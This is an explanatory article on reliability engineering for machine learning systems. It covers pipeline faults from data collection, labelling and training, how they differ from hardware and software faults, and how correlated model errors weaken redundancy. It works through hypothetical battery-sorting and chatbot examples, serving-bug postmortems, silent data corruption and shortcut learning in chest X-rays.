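# Reliability risk from data pipelines and training in AI systems

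## What reliability means for a system that learns

Reliability engineering estimates how long a product will keep working and finds out why it fails. Manufacturers first applied it to parts that wear out, and programmers later adapted it to software. Machine learning systems fit neither category well. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from examples, in a process called training. Even if its hardware is sound and its code has no bugs, it can still do the wrong thing because of a problem in the examples or the training.

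In a hypothetical recycling plant, a camera over a conveyor belt is connected to an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. The plant uses it to pick out lithium batteries before they reach a shredder, where they can catch fire. The people who labelled the training photographs went by shape, marking phone packs and coin cells as lithium and every AA cell as alkaline. Most AA cells are alkaline, but some shops sell lithium ones. In service, every lithium AA cell goes into the shredder, even though the servers answer within forty milliseconds and the code never crashes. The classifier still matches the labels on 99% of its test photographs, because the same people labelled those by the same rule.

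### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, a defect that may have been in the system for years.

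At the battery plant, the fault begins as a set of wrong labels. After training, it is also a pattern in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The pattern links the AA shape to the answer "alkaline". The fault lies dormant until a lithium AA cell comes down the belt and activates it. The classifier then holds the wrong category in memory, which is the error. The failure occurs when the sorting arm stays still and the cell drops into the shredder. The same thing happens with every lithium AA cell that follows. Engineers call such a failure systematic because it returns whenever its trigger does. Many errors never become failures. A scale under the belt could have caught this one before the cell reached the shredder, because lithium AA cells are lighter than alkaline ones.

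The chain can also repeat. Avižienis and colleagues count a component's failure as a fault in whatever receives its service, and they include the creation of a system as one way this happens. In machine learning, the labellers' failure to give correct answers becomes a fault in the training set, training carries it into the model, and the model's failure becomes a fault in the plant. By the time anyone notices a problem at the plant, the labellers will have finished their work months earlier.

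Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, meaning what people want it to do, because the written specification may be faulty. In a learned system, the labels form much of the specification, and the battery classifier hardly ever fails when measured against its labels. For systems that write out their reasoning, the line between error and failure is also open to dispute. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and declining to answer for lack of support as a success. Under the older definitions, the invalid reasoning would be only an error if the user receives just the answer.

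### Reliability as a probability

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses an international standard's definition of reliability: the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given interval and under given conditions. Engineers express this as the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. The intended job varies with the kind of system. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes it as consistent and accurate prediction for a conventional classifier, factual and appropriate output for a system that generates text or images, and planning and safe action for an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

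Let T be the time at which a system first fails, and F(t) the probability that it has failed by time t. The reliability function is

R(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t).

NIST's handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* uses fuel pumps as an example. Their lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for time to failure, with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. A pump that runs 800 hours a year has a 0.298 probability of failing within five years, so R(4,000 hours), the probability that it survives that long, is about 0.70. The chapter also compares quality to a snapshot at the start of use and reliability to a motion picture. A test accuracy score is a snapshot in this sense.

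A second quantity, the failure rate, describes how fast the survivors are failing at a given moment. With f(t) as the probability density of the failure time, IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it as

h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)].

Each quantity can be calculated from the other, because R(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the failure rate h(t) integrated from zero to t. For the fuel pumps, h(t) doubles between hour 1,000 and hour 4,000, as expected for a part that wears.

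A trained model has no parts that wear out, and sitting idle for a week puts it at no risk. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) therefore suggest measuring use instead of calendar time: cycles of use for a whole system, calls to the algorithm for a component, and miles for a self-driving car. For agents, Pan and colleagues add hours spent on tasks and the number of tool calls, which are requests the agent sends to other software.

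Counting in calls makes the arithmetic easy. If each call fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of n calls without a failure is

R(n) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

Software engineers call q the probability of failure on demand, a measure that course notes from Central Connecticut State University recommend for services with infrequent requests. Suppose that one battery in 400 at the plant is a lithium AA cell and that the classifier misses all of them. This fault alone makes q = 0.0025, and R(100) is about 0.78. If a camera shop then clears out its stock and one battery in twenty is a lithium AA cell for a morning, R(100) falls to about 0.006, even though the model has not changed.

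The "stated conditions" in the definition therefore matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues hold that the training data help to set these conditions, so an object missing from the training set lies outside the environment for which the developers built the system. NIST's formula for a system that needs all its components multiplies their reliabilities, but it applies only where the components fail independently. Ten plants that run copies of one classifier share its fault and can fail together, which is called common-cause failure.

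Measuring failures by distance instead of time can reverse a comparison between systems. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's test cars in California logged 224 disengagements, occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox's logged 58. But Pan and colleagues calculate that Waymo had fewer disengagements per 1,000 miles, at 0.083, compared with 0.120 for Cruise, 0.225 for Pony AI and 0.593 for Zoox. Disengagements are a rough measure of failure, since they need not involve a crash and the count misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

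Those cars went on driving after each disengagement, but R(t) covers only the first disengagement. NIST reserves "failure rate" for items that fail once and leave the population, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for systems that are restored to service. A classifier that misreads one picture and goes on to the next resembles a restored system, so its "failure rate", in a looser sense, is the number of failures per call, hour or mile. For chatbots and other generative systems, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) find in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that time may not be very meaningful, and they look at the overall error rate.

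Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition applies to agents yet. It assumes an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, may meet web pages and instructions that no designer listed, and works with software and users that keep changing. They therefore favour measuring what can be measured now and formalising the rest later. Their objection is weaker for narrow systems, such as one in a battery plant, where operators can define a failure and count what comes down the belt.

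### The stages of the pipeline

Engineers call the sequence of steps between the world and a running model the pipeline. A pipeline fault is one introduced while people collect, label or curate the data or train the model. The battery classifier goes through most of these steps. The example for the others is a hypothetical chatbot, built on a language model, that the same company runs to tell householders how to dispose of things.

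Collection turns some part of the world into records. Cameras at three depots photograph batteries, and a program downloads web pages for the chatbot. These records are already a sample, and any battery the depots never received is missing from it.

Labelling attaches an answer, called the label, to each of those records. The label may come from a person, an existing record such as a sales code, or another model. In a language model's first round of training, the text provides its own labels, because the task is to predict the next word or word fragment from the ones before it.

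Curation means filtering, cleaning, joining, weighting and transforming the data before training. Engineers drop duplicates and blurred pictures, match photographs to depot records, resize the images and perhaps give rare categories extra weight. This produces a training set and a held-out test set of examples that engineers keep out of training and use to estimate performance.

Training starts from the training set and a model with random weights, and ends with a model whose weights are useful. Write θ for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the model's output on example x. A loss function ℓ measures how far that output lies from the label y, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over n examples small:

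L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Gradient descent gets there in small steps. At each step the computer works out the direction in which L rises fastest, the gradient ∇L, and moves the weights a little the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples. The labels enter this calculation as given. A lithium cell with the label "alkaline" pulls the weights toward the wrong answer by the same rule that makes a correct label pull them toward the right one, and the loss falls as the model comes to agree with it. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

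Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. The chatbot's developers might use a few thousand example answers about waste. The adjusted model can keep faults from the earlier training and pick up new ones.

Reinforcement learning for a chatbot starts with the chatbot, a set of questions and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The chatbot produces several answers to a question, and the grader gives each one a score, called the reward signal. The training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained chatbot scores better, but whether its answers are also better depends on how well the grader judges quality.

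Testing does not change the weights. Engineers run the finished model on the held-out test set, and someone uses the resulting performance figures to decide whether to release it. In deployment, code prepares live inputs and passes them to the model, which produces answers and usually a log.

Retraining uses those logs, along with any corrections and new data, to make the next version. Pan and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of a repair. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, class AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to improve on the last. They also describe the decline that retraining is meant to correct. For example, a model that classifies the sentiment of social media posts starts to misclassify them when slang changes. But retraining can also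 carry a fault forward. If the battery plant logs each cell under the category the classifier assigned and trains on that log, the lithium AA cells misclassified as alkaline become new training examples of alkaline cells. Pan and colleagues consider the evidence for a system's reliability no longer valid once the model or its body of data changes.

### Three factors, and where data belong

Hong and colleagues, who are statisticians, organise the study of AI reliability under the acronym SMART: the system's structure, the metrics that express its reliability, the analysis of why it fails, the statistical reliability assessment from the data, and test planning. They sort the influences on reliability into three overlapping groups. The operating environment may differ from the one the training data represent, which is called distribution shift. The data may be noisy, contaminated or unbalanced.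 The model (the algorithm) may be more or less prone to fail. "Data" here covers the inputs in service as well as the training set, so a smeared camera lens and a wrong label both count as data problems, although only the wrong label is a pipeline fault.

They also give the factors a mathematical form. Troublesome events of several kinds arrive over time, kind j at a rate λⱼ, and each has a probability pⱼ of ending in a failure. The overall rate of failures is

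λ = Σ λⱼ pⱼ.

If the plant handles 2,000 batteries an hour, five of them will be lithium AA cells, and with p = 1 the system will fail five times an hour. Correcting the labels and retraining might reduce p to 0.02, or one failure every ten hours. Turning the camera shop away would lower λ but would not fix the fault. Pipeline faults mainly affect p, the part of the equation that describes the system itself. Hong and colleagues offer the equation as a framework for research and leave much of the modelling of how such events arrive to others.

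Researchers reviewed the 126 cases then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. They judged 72 to be related to reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Typical causes included data quality, prediction errors, model bias and adversarial attacks (inputs altered to mislead the model). News reports do not record how often systems worked, so these counts cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

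Sources classify data problems differently. Hong and colleagues treat them as software failures. There is precedent for this in *Threats to dependability*, University of Pisa lecture slides on the 2004 taxonomy, which describe software faults as affecting "programs or data". A webinar abstract from CSIAC, a US defence information centre, lists data pipeline problems among those that go beyond the traditional failures of hardware, software and human-systems integration. Mishra and colleagues treat data as a separate subsystem, alongside the model, the computing infrastructure, the code and the people. Pan and colleagues place the data pipeline under "technical component failure", together with the model and the servers.

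Different people could thus record the same battery fire as a software failure, a new kind of failure, a data failure or a component failure, so a count of how often software brings AI systems down depends on who classified the incidents. Classifying failures by where the defect entered the system avoids this problem. The fire then counts as a pipeline fault, because the defect came in with the labels.

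## How pipeline faults differ from hardware and software faults

Calling the battery fire a pipeline fault is useful only if pipeline faults behave differently from hardware and software faults. Suppose one fault of each other kind also lets lithium cells into the recycling plant's shredder. The hardware fault is a burnt-out motor in the sorting arm. The software fault is in the control program, which counts batteries in a 16-bit number that cannot go above 65,535. At 2,000 batteries an hour, the count returns to zero about every 33 hours, and the arm then reaches for the wrong place on the belt. Engineers have to fit a new motor for the first fault and change a line of code for the second, but for the pipeline fault they have to go back to photographs that somebody labelled months ago.

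### Random and systematic failure

A manufacturer that has run thousands of motors can predict fairly well how many will fail each year, but not when a particular motor will burn out. Engineers in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, call this kind of failure random hardware failure. IEC 61508, a leading international standard in the field, separates it from systematic failure. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) attributes random hardware failures to degradation, and systematic failures to causes such as incorrect specifications, software errors, human error and maintenance.

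*Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes a practical test from another standard, ISO 12489. An engineer can reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, and repairing the system without modifying it will usually leave the cause in place. Replacing a failed motor with a new one of the same model should give years of service, but a new computer running the same classifier will still send the next lithium AA cell into the shredder.

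Over a product's life, the failure rate h(t) often traces a bathtub curve. It starts high, because parts with manufacturing defects fail early. It then stays low and roughly constant for most of the product's life, and rises again as parts wear out. The Weibull distribution, which described the fuel pumps, can represent each stretch:

h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1),

where η is the characteristic life and k the shape parameter. The rate falls when k is below 1, stays constant when k equals 1 and rises when k is above 1. On the flat stretch, where h(t) is a constant λ, the reliability function is simply R(t) = exp(−λt). Manufacturers can shorten the first stretch by running parts before they sell them, and owners can avoid the last by replacing parts in time.

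*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the bathtub curve to AI. In this account, early failures come from flawed algorithms or inaccurate training data, random failures from unexpected inputs in service, and wear-out failures from changes in the world since training. The curve fits AI only loosely. The post's example of a random failure is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car struck a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the post, the system had no training for jaywalking. But the same gap would remain the next time the car encountered a jaywalker, so the failure is systematic. The wear-out stage also fits poorly, because a model's accuracy falls when its inputs change, which may happen in the second week or never.

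Pipeline faults therefore belong with the systematic ones. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) argues that because IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, all the faults of a medical machine learning system would be systematic too. It likens biased datasets to software bugs, while noting that the standard was not explicit about machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues instead that learned models are stochastic by nature and so suffer from random errors as well. Training does involve chance, and a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. But if bad training examples make a chatbot answer some question wrongly 30% of the time, that error rate will be the same next year, even though individual answers vary.

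Engineers can estimate the battery classifier's probability of failure, 0.0025 per battery, by counting failures. They cannot look such a figure up in a parts handbook, and it holds only for one mix of batteries. By contrast, *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) states that the probability of software failure cannot feasibly be measured directly, so engineers must analyse the risk qualitatively. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also rejects hardware techniques for machine learning models.

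Systematic faults were a large problem before machine learning. The IEC's overview reports a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% to the specification and 21% to design, implementation, installation and commissioning. So almost two thirds of the incidents had causes that were present before the system went into use. The sample is small, but it suggests that the labels are a good place to look for systematic faults in a learned system.

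The three kinds of fault compare as follows:

| | Random hardware failure | Software fault | Pipeline fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Wear, heat, radiation or a weak part | A mistake in specification, design or code | A mistake in collecting, labelling or curating data, or in training |
| Trigger | Chance, at a rate that depends on age and stress | A particular input or state of the program | An input of the kind that the mistake affected |
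| Visibility | Usually a part that stops working | Often a crash or error message, sometimes only a wrong result | Usually a wrong answer that looks normal |
| Location | One part of one machine | Particular lines of code, in every copy | Many examples and many weights, in every copy |
| Effect of redundancy | An identical spare helps a great deal | Identical copies do not help; separately written versions may | Identical copies do not help; models with different training may |
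| Repair | Replace the part | Change the code and test what depends on it | Correct the data or the training, retrain, and test everything again |

The boundaries between fault types are less clear than the columns imply. Analog Devices' article points out that a wider metal track on a chip might have prevented a supposedly random failure, which would make it a design fault. For safety work, the remedy matters more than the label, and redundancy is the remedy that differs most across fault types.

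### What shared training does to redundancy

Suppose that three independent channels judge every battery, each with its own camera and processor, and the arm follows the majority. Each channel fails on 1% of batteries, so p = 0.01. The vote fails when at least two channels fail together:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003.

That is 0.03%, about 34 times better than a single channel.

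Now suppose that all three classifiers learned from the same photographs, and that half of each channel's failures come from faults in those photographs or their labels. On 0.5% of batteries all three channels fail at once, and voting cannot help. Each channel also has its own independent failures on roughly another 0.5%, and two of these coincide on about 3 × 0.005² = 0.000075 of batteries. The total is

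0.005 + 0.000075 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.5%. The system fails 17 times as often as it would with independent channels, and only half as often as one channel alone. Fifty channels would do hardly any better, since the shared 0.5% would remain.

Reliability engineers write β for the shared fraction of failures, which gives the approximation

P(system fails) ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

Even if β is only 5%, the system fails on 0.077% of batteries, more than twice the figure for independent channels.

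The value of β in the example is invented, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often real models fail alike in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, on questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so a buyer who takes the best model from each of three companies should not expect three independent channels.

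Shared training data may not explain all of this agreement. Some wrong options are plausible enough to mislead anyone. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models also voted, which may explain part of the gap.

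How often models fail together varies with the task. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model in the comparison was wrong on 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each of the 130 questions covered was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. The paper also explains that pairwise correlations are not enough to predict how often all the models fail together, because with three or more models the same correlations are compatible with different probabilities of joint failure. A statistical model fitted to the pairs underestimated the 5.2% by a factor of about two and a half.

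Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the reduction was only 0.18 wrong answers per 100 questions. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it was 4.3 per 100, but the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. That could still be worthwhile at the battery plant, where a person could inspect the undecided cells.

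Asking one chatbot the same question three times is a weaker kind of redundancy, because a majority vote reinforces whichever answer training made more likely. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time on that question and its attempts are independent, the vote raises this to 78%. If it is right only 30% of the time, the vote lowers this to 22%.

### Are pipeline faults just software faults?

Much of this applies to ordinary software as well. Three copies of the battery counter would return to zero at the same moment, and the older taxonomies could already accommodate faults in data. For the purposes of IEC 61508, a pipeline fault is roughly equivalent to a software fault, since both are systematic. The two differ in how people find and repair them.

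An engineer who inspects the counter can compare its code with the intention to count every battery and see that the two disagree. An engineer who inspects the classifier has much less to compare. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) write in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. The plant's managers can write down that a lithium AA cell is a lithium battery, but not which patterns of pixels show one, so the photographs and labels have to supply that part of the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, recommends different safety requirements depending on whether developers can specify the function at all.

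There is also no faulty line of code to find, because the training program did what its programmers intended and each wrong label moved a great many weights by a small amount. Sculley and colleagues write that compilers and linkers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but comparable tools for data are far less common. In their example, a system keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs during a changeover. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, unaware that the model still relies on them for some products.

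Pipeline faults differ most from hardware and software faults in how hard they are to repair without side effects. A model mixes its inputs together, so a change in one can alter the weight it gives to all the others. Changes to the choice of training data, the learning settings and almost anything else in the pipeline can also have widespread effects. Sculley and colleagues call this problem CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If an input was miscalibrated during training, the model has probably adapted to the error, and even correcting the input may make its predictions worse. At the battery plant, engineers could relabel the lithium AA cells, retrain, and find that the new classifier misjudges worn phone packs that the old one got right.

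Sculley and colleagues extend the point to groups of models that vote. Such groups often work well because their members make different mistakes. Improving one member can therefore make the whole group less accurate if that member's remaining mistakes are more like those of the others.

Software repairs can also break things, but a programmer can often narrow the search for side effects by reading the code that depends on the changed line. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way with much confidence. A silent bug in training code belongs to both categories because it starts as a software fault and reaches users as a fault in the weights.

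### Serving bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models, though users might well have suspected a change to the model itself.

The first began on August 5, when some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the incident. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up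 requests tended to return to the same server.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third arose when a change to the code that selects the next word fragment exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. As a result, the system sometimes excluded the most probable fragment from selection.

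Several things made this look like a decline in the model. The servers returned fluent text instead of error messages. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and many users noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug was especially confusing because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

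The weights had been sound throughout, so engineers could look for the fault by comparing processors. A small program that reproduced the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault lay in the computation on the other chips. The same comparison would not expose the battery classifier's fault, because any computer that runs its weights correctly will call a lithium AA cell alkaline. Repair was also simpler because it required no retraining. Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4.

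Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a similar episode the following spring to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Users again thought the model had become less intelligent. Their reports were good evidence that something had failed, but not of what kind of fault had caused it.

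### What outage counts leave out

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with one of the largest and oldest machine learning pipelines at Google. It found that most of the pipeline's outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with running a system spread over many machines. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of the 96 outages were not specific to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%, that were. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by McGlohon, another Google engineer, classes 30% as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The two summaries seem to classify the outages slightly differently.

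Incident data from Microsoft support the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in the company's language model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 serious incidents. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and automatic monitoring detected about 74% of all incidents.

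The size of the non-ML majority at Google depends partly on definitions. The Stanford notes list incorrectly joined data among the causes not directly related to machine learning, but a bad join that spoils training data originates in the pipeline. Counting such cases as pipeline faults would shrink the majority, though the notes do not report how many of the 60 were of this kind. Microsoft's incidents come from serving finished models, where a wrong training label would seldom appear as a cause.

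A larger difficulty is that outages can be counted only if someone notices them. A server that times out sets off an alarm, but a wrong translation may go unnoticed by a reader who does not know the original language. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, says that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first noticed in public. Others are presumably never noticed. The cells that the battery classifier missed would not appear in a count of outages, however many there were.

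Counts also give a short incident the same weight as a long one. If the belt stops for an hour, no battery reaches the shredder. The mislabelled classifier sends five lithium cells into it every hour, or 10,000 over 2,000 working hours. The Stanford notes similarly describe failures specific to machine learning as a small portion of the total that can be more dangerous because they are hard to detect and fix.

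Training is not always to blame when answers get worse, however. In another talk, *SRE for ML* (2021), Underwood observes that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, lack of resources or serving configuration. Anthropic's two incidents fit that description well.

### When a faulty chip damages the weights

Some hardware faults end up affecting the model. In silent data corruption, hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error, and the program continues with that result. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training a Llama 3 model, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training.

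Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that fixed the order of operations, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. When they trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on the two machines, but the weights steadily diverged. The largest gradient error in any single step was 5.1% of the gradient's size.

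Most of the models that researchers fine-tuned on faulty machines did about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy machine's model scored about 91%. These experiments may overstate the risk to large training runs, since each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, while a large run would have a few among thousands.

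The training loss is a poor warning sign of hardware faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of two small language models during training. Some flips caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly erased. Flips in the queries and keys, the numbers a language model uses to decide which other words matter to the current one, hardly moved the loss at the time but left the largest lasting deviations. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which covers permanent faults in chips, also reports training runs whose loss looked normal but which produced models with different weights and behaviour.

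A chip that corrupts a training run has a hardware fault. But if the error remains in the weights, the model has a pipeline fault, and replacing the chip will not repair the model. The labellers' failure became a fault in the training set in the same way.

During training, redundancy works well because two chips are unlikely to make the same error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates to the weights and recompute the latest step when they find one. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and monitor the rest with less computation, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Ma and colleagues found that checksums built into the calculations did not detect corruption reliably, and suggest adding a machine that repeats the work of a different training machine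 at each step. Redundancy no longer protects against this corruption after training ends, because every server loads the same damaged weights.

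## Faults in data collection

Collection comes first in the pipeline, so its faults carry into every later stage. The people who gather data may leave cases out, collect misleading patterns along with useful ones, rely on material that goes out of date, or download data that a stranger planted.

### Cases that never reach the training set

Suppose that a condition occurs in a fraction p of cases, and that engineers collect n examples independently from the same mix of cases the system will meet in use. Each example lacks the condition with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them lack it is

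P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one in 10,000 batteries at the battery plant is a phone pack that has swollen out of shape. A set of 10,000 photographs would contain one swollen pack on average, but the probability that it contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The plant would need about 30,000 photographs to reduce that probability to 5%, and about 46,000 to reduce it to 1%.

One condition this rare may not matter much, but many together can. If there are 1,000 such conditions, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, they make up a tenth of all batteries. A set of 10,000 photographs would miss about 368 of these conditions, which would account for 3.7% of the batteries on the belt. If the classifier fails on all of them, the resulting failure probability is almost 15 times the one that the lithium AA cells caused.

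The formula also underestimates the chance of missing a rare case, because real examples are rarely independent. If the 10,000 photographs show 500 batteries from 20 angles each, n should be 500, and the probability that none of the batteries is swollen rises to 95%.

Having a few examples may not be enough either. Three photographs among 10,000 carry 0.03% of the weight in the average loss, so a model that gets all three wrong can still score 99.97% on the training set. A large model may instead memorise something incidental about the three, such as a scratch on the belt, and then miss the fourth swollen pack. The held-out test set will probably not reveal this, because if it has 2,000 photographs, there is an 82% chance that none of them shows a swollen pack.

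Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two datasets to train two kinds of classifier to sort pairs of genes into three classes. They varied each class's share of the training set from 1% to 98%. When the test set had equal numbers of each class, balanced training sets generally gave higher accuracy. On one dataset, though, both classifiers did best with extra examples of one class.

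Collecting more data does not help with a condition that never occurs where the data is collected. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. If all the data comes from a warm place, the probability p that a sample includes freezing weather is zero, so the probability that all n samples miss it, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 for every n.

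### How a model comes to use a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the task. Gradient descent has no means of telling shortcuts from real signs, as a very small model of chest X-rays can show. Let m be +1 if an image carries a certain hospital's marker and −1 if it does not. Let c be +1 if the lungs look cloudy and −1 if they look clear. The label y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 otherwise. The model's score is a weighted sum, s = w₁m + w₂c, and its loss is the standard logistic one, log(1 + e^(−ys)). If both weights start at zero, the first step of training changes the marker's weight by

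Δw₁ = η(2a − 1)/2,

where η is the step size and a is the share of training images in which the marker agrees with the label. The same formula, with its own value of a, applies to cloudiness.

Suppose the marker agrees with the label in 90% of images and cloudiness agrees in 75%. In the first step, the marker's weight grows 1.6 times as fast as that of cloudiness. If half the patients have pneumonia and the two features err independently, the marker's weight is twice that of cloudiness by the end of training, so the model follows the marker whenever the two disagree. A real network has to learn to detect both features from pixels, which probably favours the marker further, because a metal marker looks much the same in every image while pneumonia can be faint and varied.

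*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. Based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used Indiana's images only for testing.

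The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
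| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931, but it probably gained by telling the hospitals apart. On either hospital's images alone, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. Most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, already scores 0.861.

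A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, almost three-quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

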